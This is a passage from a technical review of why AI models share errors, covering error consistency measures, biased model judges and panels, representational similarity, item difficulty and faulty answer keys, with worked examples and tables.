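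Models may converge less on free-response questions, which offer no tempting wrong option for them to share. Liu's results on competition mathematics, where wrong answers varied, suggest this. But the multiple-choice format can also hide joint failures. Chen tested models on two versions of GPQA-Diamond. For each question in the multiple-choice version, at least one model answered correctly. Without the options, all 18 models failed the same 10 of 79 questions.

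Much of this difference probably comes from lucky guesses, which make joint failures rare on multiple-choice tests. The exact rate for the open version is uncertain because the five language models that graded the answers sometimes disagreed. It falls to 3.8 percent if one grader's approval is enough and rises to 24.1 percent if all five must approve. The result does not show whether the tested models gave the same wrong answers.

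Reasoning models have received little attention in this research. Chen left them out of the main pool, and the two leaderboard studies predate most of them. Manrique and colleagues included two but did not analyse their shared errors separately. Extended reasoning could make errors less alike if models reach answers in different ways, or more alike if it removes careless mistakes and leaves only shared misconceptions.

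None of these studies included the leading systems of late 2026. Neither Chen, Manrique and colleagues nor Li and Hai reported how similar the errors of current models are at different levels of accuracy. The rise in similarity that Goel and colleagues found in models from 2024 may have continued, stopped or reversed since.

### Effects on judges and panels

Shared errors distort results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues tested the simplest arrangement, in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge accepts any wrong answer it also gave and rejects any right answer it missed. In the earlier example, models A and B had accuracies of 90 and 80 percent. As judge, A would accept 760 of B's right answers and 36 wrong ones, and reject 40 right ones. B would score 79.6 percent, which is close to its true accuracy only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel.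 With B as judge, A would also score 79.6 percent, more than 10 points too low. On the real leaderboards, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

Language models that judge written answers tend to give higher scores to models whose errors resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between error similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Using a judge from another developer therefore does not remove the bias if the two models make similar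 mistakes.

Panels of models are less reliable than their size suggests. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, their average carries about as much information as this number of independent votes:

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Chen's pool of 15 models had an average ρ of 0.46 on the easier tests, which makes it worth about two independent votes. That is close to Kohli's estimate for a panel of nine. At this ρ, adding models cannot raise the number of independent votes above 1/ρ, or about 2.2.

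Li and Hai calculate what this means for a majority vote. If each model is right with probability p and the tetrachoric correlation is ρ, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the error rate falls from 20 percent for one model to 13.9 percent for an infinite number of them. With independent errors, it would fall to zero.

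In hiring, shared judgments among language models could lead every employer to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interview the top quarter. When 20 firms each used a different model or variant, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were probably poor fits for the job, so shared errors do not account for the whole difference.

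## Whether similar representations produce similar errors

Capable models share many errors, and they represent largely the same inputs as broadly similar. This doesn't establish that similar representations cause shared errors, because each can occur without the other, and few studies have measured both on the same models.

### Neither claim implies the other

Numbers make the earlier example of huskies and wolves concrete. Models A and B place eight photographs at identical positions on a line, and each answers "wolf" above a threshold, which is 4 in A and 7 in B:

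| Photographs | Position in both models | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three huskies | 1, 2, 3 | husky | husky |
| A husky | 5 | wolf (wrong) | husky |
| A wolf | 6 | wolf | husky (wrong) |
| Three wolves | 8, 9, 10 | wolf | wolf |

Any measure of representational similarity gives this pair a perfect score. Yet the models share no errors, and their error consistency (κ) is −0.14.

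It is just as easy to construct two models that have dissimilar representations but make the same errors. Models C and D classify eight other photographs: two huskies and two wolves on snow, and two of each on grass. C represents only the animal, as 0 for a husky and 10 for a wolf. D uses two numbers, 0 or 10 for the background and 0 or 1 for the animal, and its readout ignores the background. Both models identify every animal correctly, although the similarity of their representations, measured by CKA, is only 0.01. If the answer key lists one of the huskies as a wolf, both models are marked wrong on that photograph and no other, so κ is 1.

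*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they support the same predictions on every task that the input determines. The first example does not contradict this result, because the proof assumes ideal readouts, which use all the available information. A and B do not have ideal readouts, since a threshold of 5.5 would have given either of them a perfect score. Even with ideal readouts, models that make the same predictions on a task can have representations that contain different information, because they can discard different details that the task does not require, as C discards the background.

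The result matters in practice because developers often train readouts on similar labels, so two models with nearly identical representations would probably learn similar readouts and make similar errors. Real models' representations are much less alike. In the tests by Herbst and colleagues, even two language models shared only about five of ten nearest neighbours.

### The same answers from different representations

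Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much representations can vary when the answers stay the same. They studied the simplest network that has an internal representation. It multiplies the input x by a table of weights W₁ to get the representation, then multiplies that by a second table W₂ to get the answer:

answer = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation but leaves every answer the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. Q might stretch one direction of the representation a hundredfold, for instance, and so change which inputs are neighbours.

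Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all the weights that solve a given task as well as possible, and found that these weights can produce almost any pattern of similarity between the representations of different inputs. They also altered a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits until its representations of 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer for any training image.

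This freedom largely disappears if a network must also tolerate small random changes to its weights. In the simple networks, the solutions that best tolerate such changes all share the same pattern of similarity between inputs, and the training data determine that pattern. Requiring a network to tolerate noisy inputs or to be accurate on new data does not have this effect.

The proof therefore shows what is possible but doesn't establish what usually happens. Training methods that favour small weights may push real networks towards the common pattern. If so, models may have similar representations because of how developers train them, not just because they are accurate.

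### Errors occur near the boundary

Similarity scores can also hide differences on the inputs that matter most for errors. Suppose two models share six of ten nearest neighbours for each of 1,000 inputs, for a score of 0.60. If they shared no neighbours for the 50 inputs closest to the boundary between two categories, the score would fall only to 0.57, even though those 50 inputs could include every error either model makes.

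A tiny shift in the representation of an input near the decision boundary can change the answer while hardly affecting the input's distance from other inputs. CKA is especially insensitive to such shifts because it gives most weight to broad distinctions. Similarity scores also count differences that don't affect the answer, such as the background in model D.

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) evaluated 24 similarity measures by checking whether they track differences in models' individual predictions. They point out that this test cannot show whether a difference in predictions comes from the representation or from the readout.

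### Decision variable correlation

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) developed a measure that keeps only the part of a representation that helps tell two categories apart. They used it to compare image classifiers with each other and with two macaques.

The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images of objects from eight categories while researchers recorded about 100 neurons in each animal, in two brain areas that process visual objects. For the networks, Qian and colleagues used the last layer before the readout. The method has six steps:

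1. Choose two categories, such as cars and chairs, and collect both observers' representations of the images in them. An observer can be a network or a monkey.
2. Reduce each representation to the 25 directions in which the images vary most.
3. For each observer, find the direction that best separates the two categories.
4. Measure how far along that direction each image lies. This is the image's decision variable. A car near the midpoint is one that the observer could easily mistake for a chair.
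5. Correlate the two observers' decision variables across the images of one category. Repeat this for every category in every pair of categories, and average the results.
6. Correct for noise by splitting each observer's neurons or network units into halves, and dividing the correlation between observers by the correlation between halves of the same observer.

Step 5 keeps the categories separate because otherwise any two accurate observers would correlate highly just by placing cars on one side and chairs on the other. As an example of step 6, suppose the halves correlate at 0.8 in one observer and 0.5 in the other, and the two observers correlate at 0.36. The corrected correlation is 0.36/√(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.57.

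That happens to be the value Qian and colleagues found for the two monkeys. The networks were much less similar to the monkeys:

| Comparison | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images, with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Networks trained on larger image collections, with the monkeys | 0.24 |

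Among the 43 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys (r = −0.70). The trend also appeared in data from another monkey. These results are evidence against the idea that better vision models converge on the representations of the primate brain.

These results provide less evidence about whether networks converge with one another. The ImageNet networks were about as similar to each other as the two monkeys were to each other, and networks in the same family were more similar than networks in different families. Qian and colleagues did not report whether this similarity rose with accuracy. The networks trained to resist misleading images had an average correlation of 0.69 with each other despite their different designs, which suggests that a shared training method can make representations more alike.

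The comparison with monkeys used only two animals and fairly simple images. A classifier using only raw pixels separated pairs of categories with 70 percent accuracy, and its decision variables correlated with those of the two monkeys at 0.15 and 0.20. Some of the measured similarity may therefore come from superficial features of the images.

### Whether biased readouts inflated κ

Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks were far more consistent with each other than people were, which seems at odds with these results. Qian and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the readout, the method used to turn a network's outputs into an answer. The networks in the earlier study scored 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the researchers averaged the scores of related categories to get scores for 16 everyday ones. On unusual images, such as pictures reduced to edges, this averaging made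 the networks choose a few categories far too often.

A shared bias of this kind raises κ even if the models have nothing else in common. Suppose two networks classify equal numbers of cars and chairs, and both are biased towards "car". Each gets every car right but only 60 percent of the chairs, and their errors on chairs are independent. Both are 80 percent accurate overall, and κ is 0.25.

Qian and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting a new readout to each network's representations of the edge images, and κ between networks fell significantly. On the monkey images, where they fitted readouts to both networks and monkeys, κ averaged 0.23 between networks and was 0.22 between the monkeys.

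This is good evidence that the earlier method inflated κ, but the new readouts also made the networks more accurate, which may explain part of the drop in κ.

The argument also doesn't extend to shared errors in general. The 66 ImageNet classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared answered in their original categories, without conversion, and still had an estimated κ of about 0.6. A shared bias can also be a real cause of joint failure. If two deployed models both lean towards "car", they will mistake the same chairs for cars, however different their representations are.

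Fitted readouts are limited because they show what a representation could support rather than what the model does with it. Avitan and Golan (2025) showed in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that fitting can also obscure differences between models. They fitted 20 vision models to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, then used each model in turn to simulate human answers. When they refitted all 20 models to the simulated answers, the model that had produced them was the best predictor less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of answers. Decision variable correlation may have less of this problem because it fits its readouts to category labels rather than human choices.

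### Reading language models from the inside

If language models' shared errors arise when they produce text, reading their representations directly might avoid those errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families. Researchers can read these models' internal numbers, or activations. The models judged claims from five datasets, including simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews.

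The researchers added "Is this claim true?" to each claim and measured the model's judgment in two ways. One was the probability the model gave to the answer "Yes". The other was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. They gave the probe the difference between the activations after "Yes" and after "No". The main type of probe averages these differences separately for known true claims and known false ones, then judges a new claim by where its difference falls between the two averages.

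A shared error here means that both models accept the same false claim. Judged by their text, pairs of models did this for 30.2 percent of false claims, mainly because the models answered "Yes" too readily. Gorbett and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold so that each text reading accepted the same share of claims as the probe. They then split the shared errors into the part expected from independent errors and the part due to correlation:

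| | Text | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False claims that both models accepted | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy. The errors were no more independent than before, and with a second type of probe they were clearly more correlated than the text errors.

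The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probes were trained on labelled claims and the text readings were not. Both probes in a pair were also trained on the same claims, which could have made their errors more alike. But training them on separate claims left the correlation practically unchanged for the main type of probe and lowered it by only 0.04 for the other.

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for signs of shared errors in the models' activations. Each model's activations indicated when it was likely to be wrong, but a classifier that read both models' activations was no better at finding shared errors than one that read only the better model's.

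Checking for contradictions can find some shared errors without labels. A model that accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both claims share an error. Depending on the dataset, this check caught 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the adjusted text readings and 5 to 77 percent of those in the probes. It missed the rest, often because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

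Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With the main type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8 percent within families to 8.9 percent across them. With the other type, that share was slightly higher across families. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, so reducing it modestly has little effect on them. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so it is safer to measure a pair's shared errors than to infer them from the models' families.

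Errors remained correlated in this study when researchers bypassed the text. The study did not measure how similar the models' activations were, so it does not show whether similar representations are the reason.

### Studies that measure both kinds of similarity

*Convergence Without Understanding* did measure both. For each pair among 14 of its language models, it sorted the reasoning problems by how the two models answered and calculated CKA for each group:

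| Outcome | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.897 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |

Representations were most similar on shared failures, but they were also more similar when the models gave different answers (CKA 0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). The first result might suggest that similar representations lead to similar errors, but the second is the opposite of what we would expect if they did.

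Neither comparison is strong evidence. CKA depends on the number and variety of problems in a group, and the groups differed in both. Problem type also mattered, since CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones in science but lower in mathematics. Untrained models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high value need not reflect anything the models learned. A more useful test would be whether pairs of models with more similar representations also share more errors, but the study reports only averages over pairs.

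Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, made a comparison across pairs, but with similarity between texts instead of representations. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately. If C is the compressed length, the distance between responses x and y is:

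(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is 0.6. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance they could predict from the length of the responses and the characters in them.

Pairs of models whose writing was further apart in compression distance gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten families of tests, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once compression distance was held constant, so whether similarity predicts shared errors depends on the kind of similarity measured. But the result is not direct evidence about activations, and shared training could make both the models' writing and their errors more alike.

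Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) came closest to a causal test in *Exploring new ways*, an experiment on small image classifiers. They trained one network normally, then trained a second with a penalty, at one chosen layer, for representations that a linear formula could predict from the first network's. At middle layers, the two networks' representations became almost completely dissimilar, while accuracy stayed above 94 percent.

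κ between the networks fell from 0.52 to between 0.44 and 0.46, depending on the layer. Less similar representations therefore did reduce shared errors, but more than four fifths of the original consistency remained. This does not rule out a larger role for representations, because the layers near the readout stayed more similar, and these have the most direct influence on the answer. Both networks also learned from the same images and labels, which could produce shared errors whatever happens in the middle layers.

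### What would decide the question

On this evidence, representational convergence explains at most part of why models share errors. The experiment by Wald and colleagues suggests that similar representations contribute, but the effect was small. The evidence for convergence is also mostly about broad similarity, while errors often depend on fine distinctions, on which vision and language models agree least. Even if models with similar representations share more errors, common training data could cause both the similarity and the errors.

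A decisive experiment would change how similar models' representations are while holding the other likely causes of shared errors constant. Researchers would train many pairs of models on the same data, with a penalty or reward that makes their final representations less or more alike. The pairs would span several levels of accuracy, with the two models in each pair equally accurate. Researchers would compare the models' errors on new items with carefully checked labels, including many items near the boundaries between categories. Testing the models with both their own readouts and newly fitted ones would show how much the readouts contribute to the shared errors.

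If similar representations cause shared errors, then among pairs of models with equal accuracy, κ and the same-wrong-answer rate should rise with the similarity of their representations. If representational convergence also explains why stronger models share more errors, that trend should largely disappear among pairs with equally similar representations. If the trend remains, something else must cause it, such as the items, the labels or the training data.

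## Hard items as an explanation of shared errors

Models may fail on the same items simply because those items are hard. A cluttered photograph or an obscure question can cause errors in models that have nothing else in common. Error consistency (κ) does not remove this effect, because its chance level is calculated as if all items were equally difficult.

### How unequal difficulty raises κ

Imagine a pool of image classifiers that all get the same 48.2 percent of images right and the same 14.3 percent wrong. On the remaining 37.5 percent, each model is right or wrong by the toss of its own coin. Any two of these models will match as follows:

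| Images | Share of all images | Both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every model is right | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Every model is wrong | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Each model tosses a coin | 37.5% | 18.75% |
| Total | 100% | 81.25% |

Each model is 66.95 percent accurate, so the overlap expected by chance is 55.7 percent. κ is therefore (0.8125 − 0.557)/(1 − 0.557), or about 0.58, even though the models' errors are independent on the images where they can differ.

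More generally, let d be the probability that a model gets a particular item right. If equally accurate models have the same d on each item and otherwise err independently, then

κ = variance of d / (average d × (1 − average d))

The spread of difficulty raises κ, not the average difficulty. If every item has the same d, whether 0.5 or 0.9, κ is 0. If half the items have a d of 0.2 and half have a d of 0.8, κ is 0.36.

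Hard items can also make κ rise as models improve. Take a test where 10 percent of the items defeat every model, and each model errs independently on the rest:

| Accuracy on the solvable items | Overall accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.09 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.23 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 89.1% | 0.91 |

As models improve, they stop making the errors particular to each model, and the errors that remain are the ones they share. This counts as error convergence, but it comes from a fixed set of hard items in the test, and the models need not have acquired any new weakness in common.

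### Trivial and impossible images

The proportions in the coin-toss example come from real classifiers. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, compared 13 variants of a small network on the 50,000 ImageNet test images. They usually changed one thing at a time, such as the random starting values, the order of the training images or the architecture. They also trained two networks on separate halves of the training data.

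κ was around 0.7 whatever they changed. Allowing small random variations in the hardware's calculations had about as much effect as switching to another architecture. All 13 networks were right on 48.2 percent of the images, which the researchers called "trivial", and all were wrong on 14.3 percent, which they called "impossible".

An observed κ of 0.7 is higher than the 0.58 in the coin-toss example, so either the remaining images also differ in difficulty or the networks share something else.

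Differences in difficulty between images would be enough to explain the shared errors. Meding and colleagues found that the counts require a U-shaped distribution of difficulty, with most images either very easy or very hard, rather than one with many easy images and steadily fewer hard ones. One standard U-shaped curve, a beta distribution set to an average accuracy of 69 percent and a κ of 0.7, predicts that all 13 networks will be right on about 49 percent of the images and all 13 wrong on about 14 percent. The observed percentages were almost exactly the same. "Trivial" and "impossible" images may therefore be the two ends of a continuous scale rather than separate kinds.

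The researchers then compared 11 very different models, including a vision transformer, a heavily compressed network, a network with feedback connections, and CLIP. They counted 46.0 percent of the images as trivial and 11.5 percent as impossible. The rule seems looser this time, because the paper describes these as images that all models except one got right or wrong. If coin tosses decided whether each model got each remaining image right, κ would be about 0.52.

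The share of items that all models get right, or all get wrong, depends on which models are compared. Among the 66 older ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues studied, all were right on only 27.8 percent of the images and all were wrong on 4.7 percent. In one calculation, they assumed that some images are easy and that models err independently on the rest, though they noted that real models do not fit this exactly. Given the models' average accuracy and overlap, this assumption implies that all 66 would misclassify practically no images, but they all misclassified about 2,350.

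### What removing those images can show

Meding and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the trivial and impossible images and recalculating κ, which fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They concluded that these images had caused the high agreement, and that models with different designs do make different decisions on the rest.

One objection is that removing images on which all models agree must lower agreement. With only two models, they differ on every remaining image, so κ becomes −1 however similar they were before the removal.

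The strength of this effect with 11 or 13 models depends on whether they shared errors before the removal. The table gives κ after removal in two cases, both with an average accuracy of 50 percent. In the first, each model has an independent 50 percent chance of answering each item correctly. In the second, the probability of a right answer is spread evenly across items from 0 to 100 percent, which gives a κ of 0.33 before removal.

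| Models in the pool | κ after removal, if it was 0 before | κ after removal, if it was 0.33 before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 5 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 11 | −0.001 | 0.20 |
| 13 | −0.0002 | 0.22 |

Removal has a negligible effect on independent models in a pool of 11 or 13, because that many coins almost never all land the same way. For models that do share errors, it discards a good part of the evidence, and more if the rule allows one dissenting model. With one dissenter allowed in a pool of 11, a κ of 0.33 would drop to 0.09, which could easily be mistaken for independence.

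For the 13 variants, the published figures nearly determine κ on the images where the networks don't all agree. If κ is 0.7 overall and all the networks agree on 62.5 percent of the images, κ on the rest must be about 0.3. That is a large drop, but the networks still share errors on those images. The values near zero must come from less similar pairs, probably many of them among the 11 diverse models.

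Unequal accuracy may also have lowered κ for the diverse models. Two models that are 60 and 80 percent accurate can have a κ of at most 0.55. If 46 percent of the images are trivial and 11.5 percent are impossible, the models' accuracies on the remaining images are 33 and 80 percent, and their maximum κ on those images is 0.22.

Meding and colleagues reply that removing images does not trivially cause the drop in agreement, since two models could still agree on the remaining ones. They are right, and the test shows that agreement is concentrated on particular images, but it cannot show why.

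The counts, the κ of 0.58 and the drop to zero in the coin-toss example could arise even if no image were harder than any other. They would be exactly the same if all the networks had copied one hidden parent model on 62.5 percent of the images and tossed coins on the rest, provided the parent had the right accuracy.

### Difficulty measured without the models

Explaining shared errors by hard items is circular if a hard item is defined as one that most models miss. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) makes a similar point about single models, whose errors reflect both the difficulty of an item and the model's own weaknesses. When a pool of models has the same weaknesses, its shared errors also mix the two, so the explanation needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from the models' errors.

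Meding and colleagues showed nine people 149 pairs of images, each with one trivial and one impossible image, and asked them to pick the one that a network would find easier. They were right 81.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance, so something visible in the images evidently makes some of them hard. However, the pairs included only the extremes of difficulty. Seven of the nine people also knew something about research on such networks, and may have been predicting the networks' known weaknesses.

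To look for visible causes of the errors, a follow-up experiment had eight people describe 300 images without seeing how the models had done. The networks averaged 64 percent accuracy on images with a clear main category and 37 percent on images without one. They averaged 61 percent when the objects looked normal and 34 percent when they were presented very oddly. Accuracy also fell as the number of object categories in the image rose, but the correlation was only −0.37, which accounts for about a seventh of the variation. An image with several objects may also have a questionable label, which is a separate explanation for shared errors.

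The cleanest evidence comes from a dataset whose difficulty the researchers set themselves. Its 100 classes of random noise differ only in how much the pixel values vary. Class 2 varies twice as much as class 1, but class 100 varies only 1 percent more than class 99, so the higher classes are much harder to tell apart. Networks trained on these images had a κ similar to that on ImageNet. Consistency can therefore be high when items differ in difficulty, even if the images contain no objects.

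*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) ranked images by difficulty, using how long people took to label them and how much people agreed on the labels. Both rankings were related to the accuracy of people and of models. Rankings based on the models' own confidence or agreement predicted the models' accuracy strongly but people's much less. Models therefore share some difficulties with people but also have some of their own.

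Athreya and Malladi show algebraically that κ between a model and a group of people measures how far the model fails on the items that people find hard. This suggests that if human difficulty were all two models had in common, their error correlation would be about the product of each model's correlation with human accuracy. For Claude Opus 4.6 and SigLIP, that would be 0.81 × 0.53, or 0.43, and any higher correlation would need another explanation.

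The same reasoning explains little of the shared error on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, because whatever made those images hard for both ResNet-50 and CORnet-S did not make them hard for people. Even after allowing for variation between individual people, human difficulty would produce a κ of only about 0.01 between the two networks, whose actual κ was 0.711.

People and models also find different questions hard in language tests. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) used the official difficulty levels of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Human scores fell on harder questions, but language models' scores showed no clear decline. In Japanese quizzes, *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people did about as well as on other questions.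 Models find these questions hard because of what they read in training, so item difficulty and shared training are not fully separate explanations.

A question's content also doesn't fix how difficult it is for models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated difficulty from models' answers to translated versions of the same questions. The rank correlation of difficulty between languages averaged only about 0.48 for school mathematics and 0.47 for MMLU. Poor translations and noisy estimates may explain part of the mismatch.

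### Why similarity can be flat across difficulty levels

Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained their finding that CAPA rises with accuracy. They grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly and calculated the average CAPA at each level of difficulty. The average was nearly constant, though slightly higher on the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder.

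This need not contradict Meding and colleagues, because the two analyses measure different things. Mixing easy and hard items in a test raises κ. Goel and colleagues compared groups of questions, each of similar difficulty, so most of that effect was absent within each group. CAPA can therefore be the same for easy and hard questions measured separately, even though mixing them raises agreement.

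If difficulty alone explained the models' shared errors, CAPA would be close to zero within a group of equally difficult questions. A clearly positive value would therefore suggest a further cause. But the questions in each group were equally difficult only on average, across 130 models that ranged from very weak to strong. Two questions that 40 percent of all models answer correctly may differ greatly in difficulty for the strongest models.

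The check also does not show whether CAPA still rises with accuracy among equally hard questions, because it averages over models of all accuracies at each level of difficulty. That average can be flat even if CAPA rises with accuracy because of a fixed set of very hard items, as in the earlier table. Plotting CAPA against accuracy separately at each level of difficulty would be more informative, preferably with a measure of difficulty that does not come from the same models.

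### Difficulty does not choose the wrong answer

Difficulty can explain why models fail on the same items, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time on HELM and 42 percent on Hugging Face, both far above chance.

Difficulty can explain these rates only if some wrong options are especially attractive. For two independent models to choose the same wrong option in 60 percent of cases where both are wrong, the most popular wrong option on a four-option question would have to attract about 75 percent of wrong answers. On ten-option questions, it would have to attract about 64 percent to produce a rate of 42 percent. Both calculations assume that the other wrong options are equally popular.

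The next question is whether the wrong options that attract models also mislead people. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) offers a suitable method, using 3,202 exam questions with records of students' choices to check whether models that err pick the wrong option that students chose most often. A match would suggest that the option is tempting in general. If models agreed on a wrong option that few students chose, a weakness specific to models would be more likely.

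Numerical estimates allow a test with no answer options. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 downloadable models 529 questions that call for rough estimates. They measured each error in powers of ten and kept its sign, so an answer 100 times too high counts as +2 and one 100 times too low as −2. If difficulty only made the models less certain, their errors would be larger on hard questions but fall both above and below the true value.

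Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65, once Fortuna and Bertalanič limited the influence of extreme quantities. Part of this correlation arose because all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which pulled their answers towards roughly a million or two. After the researchers removed this trend, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the method.

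This is good evidence that question difficulty alone does not explain the models' shared errors. The cause is still unclear, because similar training texts or misleading questions could each lead models to the same wrong answers. Most of the models were also small, and the researchers had turned off extended reasoning.

### Separating difficulty from shared error

The most direct attempt to separate the two uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied it to the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Their model predicts the probability that model j is right on item i:

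P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers subtracted each prediction from the actual result, scored as 1 or 0, and correlated the residuals between models. A shared failure counts heavily if each model had a 90 percent chance of getting the item right, but hardly at all if each had only a 10 percent chance.

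The models' errors were strongly correlated when the researchers treated all items as equally difficult. When they let difficulty vary between items, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. On this reading, hard items explain most of the apparent similarity on HELM.

However, the adjustment accounts for which wrong answers models gave as well as how hard the questions were. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, turning 14,042 HELM questions into 56,168 items, so each wrong option has its own estimate of how many models choose it. In the bus question from the beginning, if 60 percent of comparable models answered 45, two models would both be expected to do so 36 percent of the time, and only matches beyond that would count as excess. If the answer is popular because all the models have the same misconception, the method treats the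 misconception as a property of the item.

Shared errors are hardest to detect when every model in the pool makes them, as a second experiment demonstrated. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared almost uncorrelated, because any item they all got wrong looked hard. The estimated correlation among OpenAI's models rose as the researchers added models from other developers. Likewise, 40 similar programs that predicted people's incomes seemed independent until the pool included programs of other types.

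Statistical adjustment alone cannot show whether hard items explain the errors that models share. Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of right and wrong answers is consistent with independent models if each item can have its own probability of success for each model. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance, on other grounds, which differences between items to count as difficulty.

Jo and colleagues fitted a version with two kinds of ability instead of one to look for structure that difficulty could not explain. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that did not match overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. The clusters corresponded more closely to the models' developers and families, which is evidence of shared errors with a common origin.

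On HELM, the models differed along only one dimension, which closely followed accuracy. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether these models err independently once difficulty is accounted for, or are too similar for the method to detect what they share. The same-wrong-answer rate rose most steeply with accuracy on HELM, so the role of difficulty is least certain on the leaderboard with the strongest apparent convergence.

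## Wrong labels and faulty grading as an explanation

Some apparent shared errors are correct answers that were marked wrong because the answer key was wrong. Suppose the key to the bus question listed 45 km/h by mistake. Two models that both calculated the true average, 40 km/h, would be marked wrong for the same answer, while a model that wrongly answered 45 would be marked right.

When the answer key is wrong for an item, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong for giving the same answer. Researchers look for this pattern as a sign of error convergence. Faulty grading can produce it even when the key is right, if the grading program rejects a correct answer because of its form.

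### How wrong keys imitate convergence

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, 50 have a wrong answer key. Two equally accurate models err independently and choose at random among the wrong options. If every key were correct, they would give the same wrong answer on 33 percent of the questions both missed, whatever their accuracy.

Let p be the models' true accuracy, b the share of wrong keys, and w = (1 − p)/3 the probability that a model chooses one particular wrong option. If the key is right, both models lose the mark with probability (1 − p)², and a third of those failures match. If the key is wrong, a model gains the mark only by choosing the wrong option in the key, so both lose it with probability (1 − w)². Their answers then match if both know the right answer or both choose the same one of the two remaining wrong options. Together:

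same-wrong-answer rate = [(1 − b)3w² + b(p² + 2w²)] / [(1 − b)(1 − p)² + b(1 − w)²]

At 70 percent true accuracy, both models are marked wrong on about 126 questions, 86 with a correct answer key and 40 with a wrong one. They give identical answers on 54 of the 126, or 43 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, the models are rarely both wrong, but both are still marked wrong on about 51 questions, 48 of which have a wrong key. Their answers match on 46 of the 51, or 91 percent.

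| True accuracy | Recorded accuracy | Joint failures due to wrong keys | Same-wrong-answer rate | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67% | 32% | 43% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 76% | 53% | 55% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 86% | 83% | 78% | 0.29 |
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 91% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 94% | almost 100% | 99% | 0.83 |

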